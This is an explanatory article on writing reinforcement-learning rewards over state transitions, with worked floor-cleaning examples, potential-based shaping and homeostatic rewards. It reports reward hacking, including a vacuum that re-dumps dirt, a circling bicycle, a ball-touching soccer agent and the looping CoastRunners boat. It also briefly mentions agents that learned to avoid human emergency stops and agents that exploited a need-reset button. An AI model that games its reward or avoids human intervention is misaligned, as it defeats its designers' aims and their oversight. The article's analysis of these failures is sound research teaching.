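# Scoring a change of state: how to write an agent's objective over transitions between world states

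## What does it mean to score a change of state?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score. Researchers call the program, or the robot it controls, the "agent", and they call everything it acts on the "environment". A designer writes a formula that scores each step of the agent's activity, and a learning procedure adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total score. In the simplest version, the formula is the only part that reflects the designer's purpose.

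Suppose the designer wants a clean floor. The formula could score the floor's condition, giving points for every moment it is clean, or score the change in its condition, giving points whenever it becomes cleaner. The behaviour that earns the most points can differ between the two, even though both seem to express the same wish. With a score for change, the outcome also depends on details that are easy to overlook, such as whether the formula deducts points for new dirt.

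### The vocabulary, on a floor of three tiles

A robot looks after a floor of three tiles, all dirty at the start. On each step it cleans one tile, dirties one tile or waits. A good scoring formula gives the robot no reason to dirty a tile.

A *state*, s, describes the world at one moment and includes everything the next step depends on. Here it lists which of the three tiles are clean, so there are eight states. An *action*, a, is what the agent does on a step. The robot has seven actions, since it can clean any of the three tiles, dirty any of them, or wait. A *transition* is one step from a state s, by an action a, to the next state s'.

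The robot's actions always work, but in general an action can fail. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, uses the notation P(s' | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to s'. If the brush missed one time in ten, the cleaner floor would have probability 0.9 and the unchanged one 0.1. The problem is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in the field, if these probabilities depend only on s and a, not on earlier events, and if the agent can observe the state and collects rewards that add up.

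The *reward* is the number a formula assigns to one step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually discounted:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward is multiplied by γ once for each step it lies in the future. *Decision Processes*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, likens γ to an interest rate or to the probability that the agent survives to take another step. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite over an endless run, as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. Without it, one point per step and a hundred points per step both add up to infinity, so comparing the totals is useless.

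A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, such as "Clean a dirty tile if there is one, otherwise wait." Its *value* in a state is the expected return from that state onward. Suppose a floor has three tiles, the reward formula gives one point per clean tile on every step, and γ is 0.9. Starting from a clean floor, this policy collects 3 points on every step, for a discounted return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Starting from three dirty tiles, it collects 0, then 1, then 2, then 3 on every later step, for a return of 0 + 0.9 + 1.62 + 0.729 × 30 = 24.39. The dirty floor therefore has a reward of zero but a value of more than 24, because value includes the rewards from later steps. A policy is *optimal* if no other has a higher expected return.

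### Three ways to write a reward

Textbooks write the reward as R(s), R(s, a) or R(s, a, s'), and the choice fixes what information the formula can use.

The reward R(s) depends only on the state. It can reward the robot for a tile being clean but not for cleaning it, because the state is the same whether the robot has just cleaned the tile or the tile has been clean all day.

R(s, a) adds the action. A designer can now charge for electricity, or pay for an attempt to clean. What the formula lacks is the result. With the brush that misses one time in ten, R(s, a) gives the same number whether or not the tile came clean, and the best it can do is to give the average. *Decision Processes* writes this out as

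R(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) · R(s, a, s'), summed over the possible s'.

An attempt that earns 1 point if it succeeds and nothing if it fails is therefore worth 0.9 points on average. The three-tile robot's actions never fail, so s and a determine s', and the average is the score of that one outcome.

R(s, a, s') depends on the states before and after an action, which makes it the natural form for "cleaner than before". *Decision Processes* gives an example in which the reward needs both states. A robot moves about a ten-by-ten grid, its moves go astray three times in ten, and it loses a point whenever it bumps into the outer wall. A bump leaves the robot on the same square, so comparing its starting and final squares shows whether it bumped. The starting square and the action are not enough to determine this, since the move may have gone astray, and neither are the final square and the action.

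Even the most general form, R(s, a, s'), depends on only one transition, so it cannot distinguish the first cleaning of a tile from the fifth unless the state includes a count.

Textbooks give little attention to how much the choice of form matters. In a footnote, *Making Complex Decisions* says that the wider form simplifies some descriptions but does not change the problem in any fundamental way. Its exercises ask the student to prove this by turning a process with rewards R(s, a, s') into a different process with rewards R(s, a) and matching optimal policies.

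Russell and Norvig switched from scoring states to scoring transitions between editions of their textbook. Their standard example is a small grid with a good exit worth +1, a bad exit worth −1 and a penalty of 0.04 for everything else. The third edition attaches the penalty to squares. The fourth, as reproduced in Hahsler's *MDP*, a set of course notes with working code, attaches it to moves. A ten-step walk to the good exit scores 0.6 in the older version, which also penalizes the starting square, and 0.64 in the newer one. The value of the starting square under the best policy rises from 0.705 in the book to 0.745 in Hahsler's calculation, and the values of the other open squares also rise by 0.04. Adding the same constant to every walk that reaches an exit doesn't change how those walks rank, so the switch from states to transitions is harmless here, though it won't always be.

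### Four formulas for one floor

Let N(s) be the number of clean tiles in state s. Four formulas for the robot cover most of what designers do with larger systems.

- The level score, R(s) = N(s), pays one point per step for each tile that is clean as the step begins.
- The gain score, R(s, a, s') = N(s') − N(s), pays a point when a tile becomes clean and takes one away when a tile becomes dirty.
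- The one-sided gain score, R(s, a, s') = max(0, N(s') − N(s)), pays the same point for a cleaned tile and charges nothing for a dirtied one.
- The fixed bonus pays 3 points whenever the last dirty tile becomes clean, that is, when N(s) is below 3 and N(s') equals 3. It pays nothing otherwise.

The bonus is 3 so that cleaning the whole floor once earns as much as it does under the gain score. Here is what each formula assigns to a run in which the robot cleans the floor, dirties the last tile it cleaned, cleans that tile again and then waits.

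| Step | Action | Clean tiles, before and after | Level score | Gain score | One-sided gain score | Fixed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0 → 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | clean | 1 → 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | clean | 2 → 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | dirty | 3 → 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | clean | 2 → 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | wait | 3 → 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain score penalizes the damage on step 4, as soon as it happens. The level score also penalizes it, but a step late and less visibly, because the robot receives 2 points on step 5 instead of the 3 it would have received without the damage. The other two formulas give no penalty for the damage and then reward the repair on step 5. Steps 3 and 5 are the same transition, with the same tile cleaned from the same state, so no formula of the form R(s, a, s') could reward step 3 without also rewarding step 5. On step 6, when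 the floor is clean and there is nothing to do, only the level score gives a reward.

The fixed bonus resembles a common way of rewarding a finished job. *Decision Processes* models reaching a goal by rewarding the agent for entering a stopping state, which it can never leave and where it earns no further reward. The three-tile floor has no stopping state, so the robot can carry on after finishing the job.

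### The vacuum cleaner that brings in dirt

The robot is based on a textbook example. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their first edition, Russell and Norvig (1995) ask how an outside observer should judge an agent that vacuums a floor. One plausible measure, they suggest, is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. But they warn in a footnote that some clever agent "is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning", clean it up quickly and score well. The observer really wants to measure how clean the floor is, they add, but weighing the dirt is easier. This explains why a sensible person would choose the bad measure.

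By the third edition of 2010, the warning had moved into the main text and the trick had become simpler. In that edition's *Intelligent Agents* chapter, the agent cleans the floor, dumps all the dirt back and cleans again, so it needs no dirt from outside. The chapter now also spells out a remedy, which is to award one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. Its general rule is to base the measure on "what one actually wants in the environment", not on how one thinks the agent should behave. The fourth edition, as quoted in the reading notes *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, has "wants to be achieved in the environment". The added words make little difference, though "achieved" suits a job with an end somewhat better than a condition to maintain.

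In the terms of the three-tile example, Russell and Norvig criticize the one-sided gain score and propose the level score instead. Their criticism does not apply to the plain gain score, which would subtract a point for every tile the robot dirtied. They showed that an objective should not reward cleaning while ignoring the dirt that makes more cleaning possible, but not that it should never reward change. Whether subtracting points for the dirt is enough depends on what gains and losses add up to over a whole run.

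The reinforcement-learning researcher Brad Knox makes the same distinction between a result and the motions that lead to it in his talk *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. In his example, an agent has to reach a goal square in as little time as possible. A reward of −1 per step until it arrives gives a return equal to minus the time taken, so maximizing the return is exactly the task. A reward of 1 for each move towards the goal, and 0 for any other move, gives a return equal to the number of approaching moves, so maximizing it means making many such moves rather than arriving soon.

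The level score has a limitation too. The third edition points out that an agent that does a mediocre job all the time can reach the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. A floor that always has two clean tiles earns the same undiscounted total as one that alternates between three and one, if the second spends equal time at each level. If the owner prefers one of these floors, a different measure of the state has to replace N(s).

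### Reward, utility and goal

People use "what the agent is after" to mean a reward formula, a utility function or whatever a trained agent ends up pursuing, and these can differ.

A reward formula scores single steps, while a utility function for a problem that unfolds over time ranks whole histories. *Making Complex Decisions* connects the two by assuming that if two histories begin with the same state, dropping that state should not change which one is preferred. Only two coherent ways to assign utility satisfy this assumption, the plain sum of rewards and the discounted sum. *Decision Processes* lists similar conditions for discounting and calls them quite strong, since they exclude goods that complement or replace each other. For example, someone might reasonably care about a clean floor in the morning only if it is still clean when guests arrive in the evening. Separate scores for morning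 and evening can't add up to that preference unless the evening's state includes a record of the morning.

Vocabulary makes the confusion worse. In Knox's comparison of fields, "utility" in utility theory and "fitness" in evolutionary algorithms both correspond to the return, and neither field has a counterpart for the reward. Equating reward with utility therefore confuses a single reward with the total. Russell and Norvig use "utility" in another sense, to mean the value of a single state under an optimal policy.

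A trained agent's goal, if it has one, is distinct from the objective used to score it. Russell and Norvig noted in 1995 that the performance measure is not part of the agent's program. An outsider applies it, and an agent can score well without representing it, as in their example of a routine that computes square roots. Knox similarly notes that training on a well-specified problem may still produce a badly behaved solution.

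It helps to study the formula separately from the learner. Given where runs start, a reward formula and a discount factor determine how all policies rank by expected return, before any agent has learned anything. For a floor of three tiles, a reader can work out this ranking on paper. Under each of the four formulas, does the highest-ranked policy clean the floor and leave it clean, or does it keep dirtying the floor to clean it again?

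## What does a sum of gains add up to?

Under the gain score, a robot receives the difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) on every step. On the three-tile floor, Φ is N, the number of clean tiles. Most of these differences cancel over a run. The remainder determines how policies rank, and its size depends on the discount factor.

### Without discounting, only the two ends count

Call the successive states of a run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over three steps, the gains are

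[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

Φ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does Φ(s₂). Only Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) survives. A fourth step would cancel Φ(s₃) and put Φ(s₄) in its place, so for a run of n steps

sum of gains = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The robot's total is the number of clean tiles at the end minus the number at the start, whatever it does in between. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force field in physics, where moving between two points takes the same energy along every route.

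For some purposes, a designer should want a run's total score to depend only on its first and last states. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) ask which formula can represent a person's preferences between runs, and between gambles over runs. To the usual axioms of expected utility they add one called path-obliviousness. It implies, among other things, that two runs with the same first state and the same last state are equally good. Provided that some starting state leads to all the others, preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some function Φ gives each run the utility Φ(last) − Φ(first). The preferences also determine Φ, apart from its zero point and unit.

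Their examples of activities where only the result matters are chess, tennis and freestyle swimming. In gymnastics, figure skating and diving, the whole performance matters. Swimming races are decided by time, so swimming fits the first group if the state includes the clock, because touching the wall after 50 seconds and after 55 are then different final states. Without a clock in the state, an undiscounted gain score gives a fast swimmer and a slow one the same score.

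### Ten steps on the floor

Here are three ways the robot could spend ten steps, starting from three dirty tiles. In the second, it cleans the floor and then alternates between dirtying a tile and cleaning it again.

| Run | Level score | Gain score | One-sided gain score | Gain score with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean at once, then wait | 27 | 3 | 3 | 2.71 |
| Clean, then dirty and re-clean in turn | 23 | 2 | 6 | 2.14 |
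| Wait seven steps, then clean | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.30 |

The level column counts clean tiles at the end of each step, because the derivations below use those states. Counting at the start of each step, as in the earlier table, gives 24, 21 and 3. The two counts differ by N(last) − N(first), which is the gain score. The ranking is the same either way.

The level score ranks the runs as most owners would. The robot loses 21 points by idling for seven steps. It loses only 4 by repeatedly dirtying a tile, because the floor still has at least two clean tiles most of the time.

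Under the undiscounted gain score, the prompt robot and the idle one tie at 3. The robot that keeps making a mess scores 2 only because the run stops just after it dirties a tile. With an eleventh step, it would clean that tile and all three would tie. An undiscounted gain score therefore gives a robot no reason to hurry, or to avoid damage that it repairs before the end. That may be fine if guests arrive at a fixed hour and nobody sees the floor before then, but not if people walk on the floor all day.

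The one-sided score leaves out negative differences, so the losses from dirtying no longer cancel the gains from cleaning. It therefore ranks the mess-making robot first, and each further round of dirtying and cleaning would add another point.

In the last column, discounting has restored the order of the level column. This is no accident of the numbers.

### With discounting, the levels come back

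Take the same three steps and multiply each later reward by γ once more:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

Φ(s₁) now enters with weight 1 and leaves with weight γ, so a fraction 1 − γ of it remains. Φ(s₂) enters with weight γ and leaves with weight γ², so γ(1 − γ) of it remains. Φ(s₃) enters with weight γ² and never leaves. For n steps, the total is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻²Φ(sₙ₋₁)] + γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ).

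If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ stays within bounds, the last term shrinks to nothing:

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The agent can't influence s₀, and 1 − γ is a positive constant, so the agent can improve only the bracketed term, which is the discounted sum of the levels it will pass through. Over an endless run, the gain score and the level score therefore rank all policies in the same order. The identity holds for every run, so it also holds on average when outcomes are random.

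This holds in the floor example. If the three runs in the table continue for ever with γ at 0.9, cleaning at once has a level return of 24.39, as calculated earlier. The robot that keeps dirtying and re-cleaning gets 20.94, and the one that waits seven steps first gets 11.67. Their gain returns are 2.71, 2.33 and 1.30, each a ninth of the level return. The ratio is (1 − γ)/γ because Φ(s₀) is zero here and the level score starts counting one step earlier, so it discounts each later state by one more factor of γ.

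The mess-making robot scores 2.33 in the endless run but 2.14 in the table. The difference comes from the last term of the n-step formula. Its weight, γⁿ⁻¹, equals the total weight the final state would receive if it lasted forever. A run that stops just after the robot dirties a tile therefore scores as if that tile stayed dirty forever.

In short runs, this can reverse the ranking. Suppose one robot cleans a three-tile floor in three steps, keeps it clean for four and dirties it again in the last three. Another sits idle for six steps, cleans the floor in three and waits for one. Adding up the clean tiles after each step gives 21 for the first robot and 9 for the second. The discounted gain score gives 1.41 and 1.44, so the second robot wins narrowly. Whether this ranking is a mistake depends on what happens after the tenth step. It is easy to defend if the floor stays as the robot left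 it.

Discounting also has less effect as γ approaches 1. With γ at 0.99, cleaning at once earns 2.97 and waiting seven steps first earns 2.77. Cleaning at once still earns more, but the difference is small, and a learning procedure that works from noisy samples may have trouble detecting it.

### One extra γ makes every policy equal

A very similar formula has a very different effect. Multiply the new state's Φ by the discount factor, so that each step earns γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The discounted sum over three steps is then

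[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

Here Φ(s₁) is added and then subtracted with the same weight γ, so it again cancels completely. Jenner and colleagues write the sum over n steps as γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). For an endless run with bounded Φ, they get −Φ(s₀), so every policy has the same return.

With γ at 0.9, the robot's three cleaning steps now earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Each later step of waiting on the clean floor earns 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3. After discounting, the cleaning steps add up to 2.187 and waiting forever adds up to −2.187, so the robot's total is zero, the same as if it had never moved.

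A run that stops early leaves a small remainder. After ten steps, the remainder is 1.05 if three tiles are clean and 0.70 if two are, regardless of how the robot reached that state.

Jenner and colleagues also prove the converse for endless runs with bounded rewards. If a reward formula gives the same return to all runs from the same starting state, it must have the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some bounded Φ. Designers add a term of this form to another reward because it doesn't change how runs from the same state rank. A designer who wants progress to be the objective has to leave out the γ and use Φ(s') − Φ(s).

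### Pay for staying, pay for leaving

So far, the robot could not change the length of a run. Now it has one more action, driving onto its charger, which ends the run.

Under the level score N(s), a robot on a clean floor earns 3 points for every step it stays away from the charger, so it has no reason to finish. Suppose the designer tries to fix this by subtracting 3 from the score at each step, so that the robot loses a point per step for each dirty tile. In runs of fixed length, this would lower every policy's total by the same amount and leave the best policy unchanged. Here the length of the run depends on the policy, so the subtraction can change which policy is best. Starting from three dirty tiles, the robot loses 3 points if it drives straight to the charger and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 if it cleans first, so the best policy is to leave the floor dirty.

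The undiscounted gain score is 0 for leaving at once and 3 for cleaning first. Waiting adds 0, so extra steps spent waiting don't change the score. Adding a constant to Φ doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels.

Researchers have met both problems in adversarial imitation learning, where a program called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed that one common version of this reward is never negative and another is never positive. Whatever the expert did, the first version gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, and the second gives it a reason to end the episode early.

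The paper shows the first effect with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The discriminator's ideal scores give a reward of about 0.3 for the first move and 0.477 for the second. An agent can instead step back from state 2 to state 1 before finishing. The step back is nothing like the expert's behavior and earns about zero, but the agent then repeats the first move and gets the 0.3 again. With γ at 0.99, the total discounted reward is 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the detour. The expert's route would score higher only if the reward for the first move were less than 0.01.

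Kostrikov and colleagues trace the problem to the reward an agent receives after a run ends, which is often zero by default. Ending the run is then worse than continuing to earn positive rewards, but better than continuing to earn negative ones. To correct this, they also learn a reward for the finished state.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. A pair of tasks in *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small tests for learning algorithms, can expose either one. In both tasks, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the run. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that tends to end runs early does well on the second task and badly on the first, so a good result on only one task is weak evidence that an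 algorithm learns well.

Ending a run can change an agent's behaviour even without a penalty. In one experiment from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), the run ended whenever a human expert triggered an emergency stop, and the reward for interventions was always zero. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed, because each stop cut off all the other rewards. The paper's remedy is to end the run but still count the estimated value of the state the agent had reached.

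With negative rewards, the agent may not even need an exit. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, reduced task success to zero in every run. The paper calls this an inaction trap.

Gain scores can also cause problems when an episode ends. If the software records Φ as zero once the robot is on its charger, docking after a thorough clean subtracts 3 points, which cancels everything the robot gained. Without that reset, if the floor gets dirty by itself, a robot that docks while the floor is spotless keeps its 3 points, while one that stays on duty may lose them. The gain score doesn't reward the length of an episode, but an agent that expects losses still has a reason to end the episode before they occur.

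### Hunger as a gain score

One of the most fully developed uses of gain scores comes from the study of animals. Bodies keep temperature, water and blood sugar close to certain values, called set points. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that food is rewarding because it reduces a need. Keramati and Gutkin turned this idea into a reward formula in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and developed it at length in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

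They describe the body's condition H as a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, with set points h₁*, h₂* and so on. The "drive" D measures how far the body is from all its set points at once:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|^p + |h₂* − h₂|^p + …)^(1/q),

where p and q are adjustable. With both at 2, it is ordinary distance. The reward for a step is the reduction in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

This is the gain score with Φ = −D. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises it also keeps its body as stable as it can. Write D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the successive drives, and compare all paths that end at the set point, where the drive is zero. By the same regrouping as before, the discounted sum of rewards is

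D₀ + (γ − 1)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

D₀ is fixed and γ − 1 is negative, so the path with the largest return has the smallest discounted deviation. The proof requires γ to be below 1 because when γ equals 1, the second term disappears, and a path that nearly kills the animal has the same return as the shortest path to the same end state.

Keramati and Gutkin take this to explain why animals discount the future at all, since seeking reward would not keep them stable otherwise. The algebra supports a narrower conclusion, that discounting is necessary if reward is a *change* in drive. An animal that suffered a penalty of D at every moment would stay near its set points without discounting, at least over a life of fixed length.

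Their own illustration blurs this. They imagine an hour's walk over a hill, in which height stands for drive, and write that, without discounting, the summed height depends only on where the walk starts and ends. That is true of the sum of the climbs and descents, which cancel, but the sum of the heights is lower for a walker who spends most of the hour at the bottom.

The 2011 paper has a neater example of what discounting does. An animal gets a signal that it is about to enter a cold place, where its temperature will fall by l. It can shiver beforehand and warm itself by k. The cold arrives one step later, and one step after that the temperature returns to normal. Without discounting, every choice of k earns zero, because the animal starts and ends at its normal temperature. With discounting, the total is

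−(1 − γ)[D(k) + γD(l − k)],

where D(k) is the drive at a distance k from normal. For γ just below 1, Keramati and Gutkin find that the best choice is to warm up by half the coming drop. The animal is then slightly too warm for a step and slightly too cold for the next. This result depends on the shape of D. If D is squared distance, the best k is γl/(1 + γ), just under half. If D is plain distance, the best choice is not to shiver at all, since the early deviation weighs more than the later one.

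In their 2014 paper, Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents with this reward and compared them with published experiments. In one experiment, animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after the same signal every day. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents, which could either warm themselves or do nothing, also learned to warm up at the signal. In another simulation, agents preferred a steady food supply to an erratic one with the same average, because the reward penalizes a rare large deviation more than frequent small ones.

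Thirst is harder for the theory to explain. In one experiment, thirsty animals pecked a key that delivered water to the mouth, more and more often at first, then less often once they had drunk enough. When the key sent the same water through a tube into the stomach, they never learned to peck it regularly, although the water met their need just as well. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the reward is an *estimated* gain, which the animal bases on taste and smell. This would also explain why animals work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. But it weakens the theorem. As they point out, seeking reward keeps the body stable only while the estimates are unbiased. Errors in the estimates need not cancel the way true differences do.

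They model overeating by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward for each helping of very tasty food. T is not a difference between two states, so no later step cancels it, and the simulated agents settle above their set point. If D is squared distance, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the nutritional content of a helping.

These simulations reproduce findings that psychologists already had, and Keramati and Gutkin chose a range for p and q that suits those findings. The match makes the theory biologically plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, and the proof does not depend on the match.

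### Artificial agents with needs

Researchers have begun to give such rewards to machines. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), recommends the framework for AI and autonomous robots, and *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes making an agent's internal condition its primary reward. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents learn from Keramati and Gutkin's formula multiplied by a constant. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) reports from this line of work that agents helped a partner only when their own drive included the partner's deviation from its set points, so scoring the change in a drive was not enough to make them helpful.

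Since a drive is never negative, the identity also caps the return at the drive the agent started with. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a capped reward is still worth exploiting. In its small grid world, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earned one reward for reaching the goal and another equal to the reduction in its drive. It had three needs, for seeing new views, grasping objects and opening doors, which grew over time. The drive was the sum of their squares. Each need started at 0.5, so the starting drive, and therefore the cap, was 0.75. Some agents also had a button that reset all three needs to zero without penalty.

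An agent that never reaches the goal cannot earn more than 0.75. By Metoyer's calculation, pressing the button once or twice and then walking to the goal earns at least 1.46. The formula therefore ranks the policies correctly. Yet only 2 of 80 training runs with the button learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it, from the same random starting conditions. In a second task, the counts were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. In the first task, the agents with the button earned about 0.7, which is close to the 0.75 limit and less than half of what they could have earned. Their choice of actions stayed close to random.

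Metoyer calculated the best returns only after the experiments, for 200 sampled layouts of each task. The calculation also assumes full knowledge of the grid, while the agents saw only a small window in front of them. Even so, the gap between 0.7 and 1.46 is wide, and the ceiling did nothing to close it, whereas a penalty for pressing the button did. In the setting where Metoyer varied this penalty, 1 run in 20 learned the task with no penalty, 3 in 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1.

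## When does paying for progress make an agent go in circles?

A robot that dirties a tile and cleans it again ends in the state where it began. The plain gain score gives this round trip a total of zero, while the one-sided gain score gives it a point every time. A *closed loop* is a stretch of a run that returns to its starting state. Adding up the scores around closed loops shows whether a formula rewards net progress or something an agent can repeat.

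### The closed-loop condition

Let F(s, s') be the score for a step from s to s'. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other, as it can on the three-tile floor. Then the scores around every closed loop sum to zero exactly when F is a difference of levels, meaning that F(s, s') = Φ(s') − Φ(s) for some function Φ.

One half of the proof uses the same cancelling sum. If F is a difference of levels, its values over a run add up to Φ(last) − Φ(first), which is zero for a loop because the first and last states are the same.

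For the other half, suppose every loop sums to zero. We can construct Φ by picking a reference state, such as the floor with three dirty tiles, and defining Φ(s) as the total score along a route from there to s. This definition makes sense only if all routes to s have the same total. To see that they do, take any two of them and one route from s back to the reference state. Each outward route forms a loop with the route back, and both loops sum to zero, so the two outward routes have the same total. Extending a route to s by one more step, to s', gives a route to s' with total Φ(s) + F(s, s'). That total is also Φ(s') by definition, so F(s, s') = Φ(s') − Φ(s).

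Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, prove a version of this for agents that work through a series of images and collect evidence for an answer. They measure progress from 0 to 1, as roughly the share of subgoals that the evidence supports. A step's score may depend only on progress before and after the step. Their proof lets progress jump between any two values, so it needs to consider only loops of up to three steps, the longest going from 0 to one value, then to another and back to 0.

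The proof requires that the agent can return to states it has left. Suppose a robot can clean a tile but never dirty it, and a formula gives extra reward for cleaning the left tile first. The only loops consist of waiting, which gives no reward, so the formula passes the test. Yet two routes to the same clean floor give different total rewards, which can't happen when the reward is a difference of levels. Jenner and colleagues have a test for such cases that compares pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end, such as cleaning left then right and cleaning right then left. They call the difference between the two discounted totals the *curl*, after a similar quantity in vector calculus.

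### What a positive loop is worth

If the rewards around a loop add up to a positive number c, an agent earns nc by going around it n times. Without discounting or a time limit, that total eventually exceeds any fixed reward for finishing the job.

Discounting makes the loop's value finite. Under the one-sided score with γ at 0.9, a robot on a clean floor that alternates between dirtying a tile and cleaning it earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, which is 4.74, while waiting earns nothing. If the designer offers a prize for ending the run on the charger once the floor is clean, the prize has to exceed 4.74 for the robot to stop, or 49.7 with γ at 0.99.

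If the robot starts with three dirty tiles, the optimal policy under this score is to clean all three first, because that earns a point on every step, while dirtying a tile and cleaning it again earns a point only on every other step. The robot starts making dirt once all the tiles are clean, so someone who watched only the first three steps would see nothing wrong.

A positive loop isn't always a fault. Waiting on a clean floor is a positive loop under the level score, and the owner of a busy floor wants the agent to do that. But for a job with an end, Chen and colleagues show that a level score can rank an agent that never answers above one that finishes the task. Suppose a task has ten equal subgoals, the last of which is the answer, and an agent has ten steps. An agent that completes nine subgoals in its first step and then stalls scores 0.9 on each of the ten steps, for a total of 9.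 An agent that completes one subgoal per step scores 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1, or 5.5. The comparison is lopsided because the first agent does nearly all its work at once. In training, scoring the change in progress instead of its level raised the completion rate on 500 test episodes by a modest 3.2 percentage points.

An agent gains nothing by repeating a loop with a negative sum. If no loop has a positive sum and the number of states is finite, the total for any run has an upper limit. Let Φ(s) now be the *highest* total on any route from the reference state to s. Extending the best route to s by one step gives a route to s', so Φ(s) + F(s, s') is at most Φ(s'). Each step therefore adds at most Φ(s') − Φ(s), and a whole run adds up to at most Φ(last) − Φ(first). A designer can therefore add a penalty for electricity use to a gain score without creating a loop that the agent gains by repeating,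 even though the result is no longer a difference of levels.

### The cyclist and the soccer player

The best-known loops come from small programs that researchers trained from scratch on a single task. These historical cases are useful because the formulas are simple enough that we can see exactly what went wrong.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

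This is a one-sided gain score in which Φ is minus the distance to the goal. If the goal is at a distance D from the start, a bicycle riding in a circle of radius r around the start comes as close to the goal as D − r and goes as far away as D + r. Each lap gains 2r metres and loses them again. If the reward was proportional to the ground gained, every lap earned the same reward as riding 40 to 100 metres straight at the goal, and the half of the lap spent moving away was not penalised.

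In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem using a row of four squares with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move between squares earns −1, and the move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right between squares. Moving right then earns 2 and moving left still earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. Rewards are not discounted, so the agent always does better by making another round trip before entering the goal. The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for each move to the left. A round trip then earns −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

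*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces several well-known failures of this kind to added rewards that are not differences of a potential. In one example, designers rewarded a soccer-playing agent for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible.

The cyclist's designers rewarded a change without penalizing the opposite change. The soccer player's designers rewarded touching the ball, which is an event with no opposite to penalize. To reward a change instead, they would have needed to define a state such as "our team has the ball", then add a point for entering it and subtract one for leaving it. Hovering near the ball would then earn nothing after the first touch.

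### Boats, targets and shields

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for moving around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, though the score doesn't measure racing skill.

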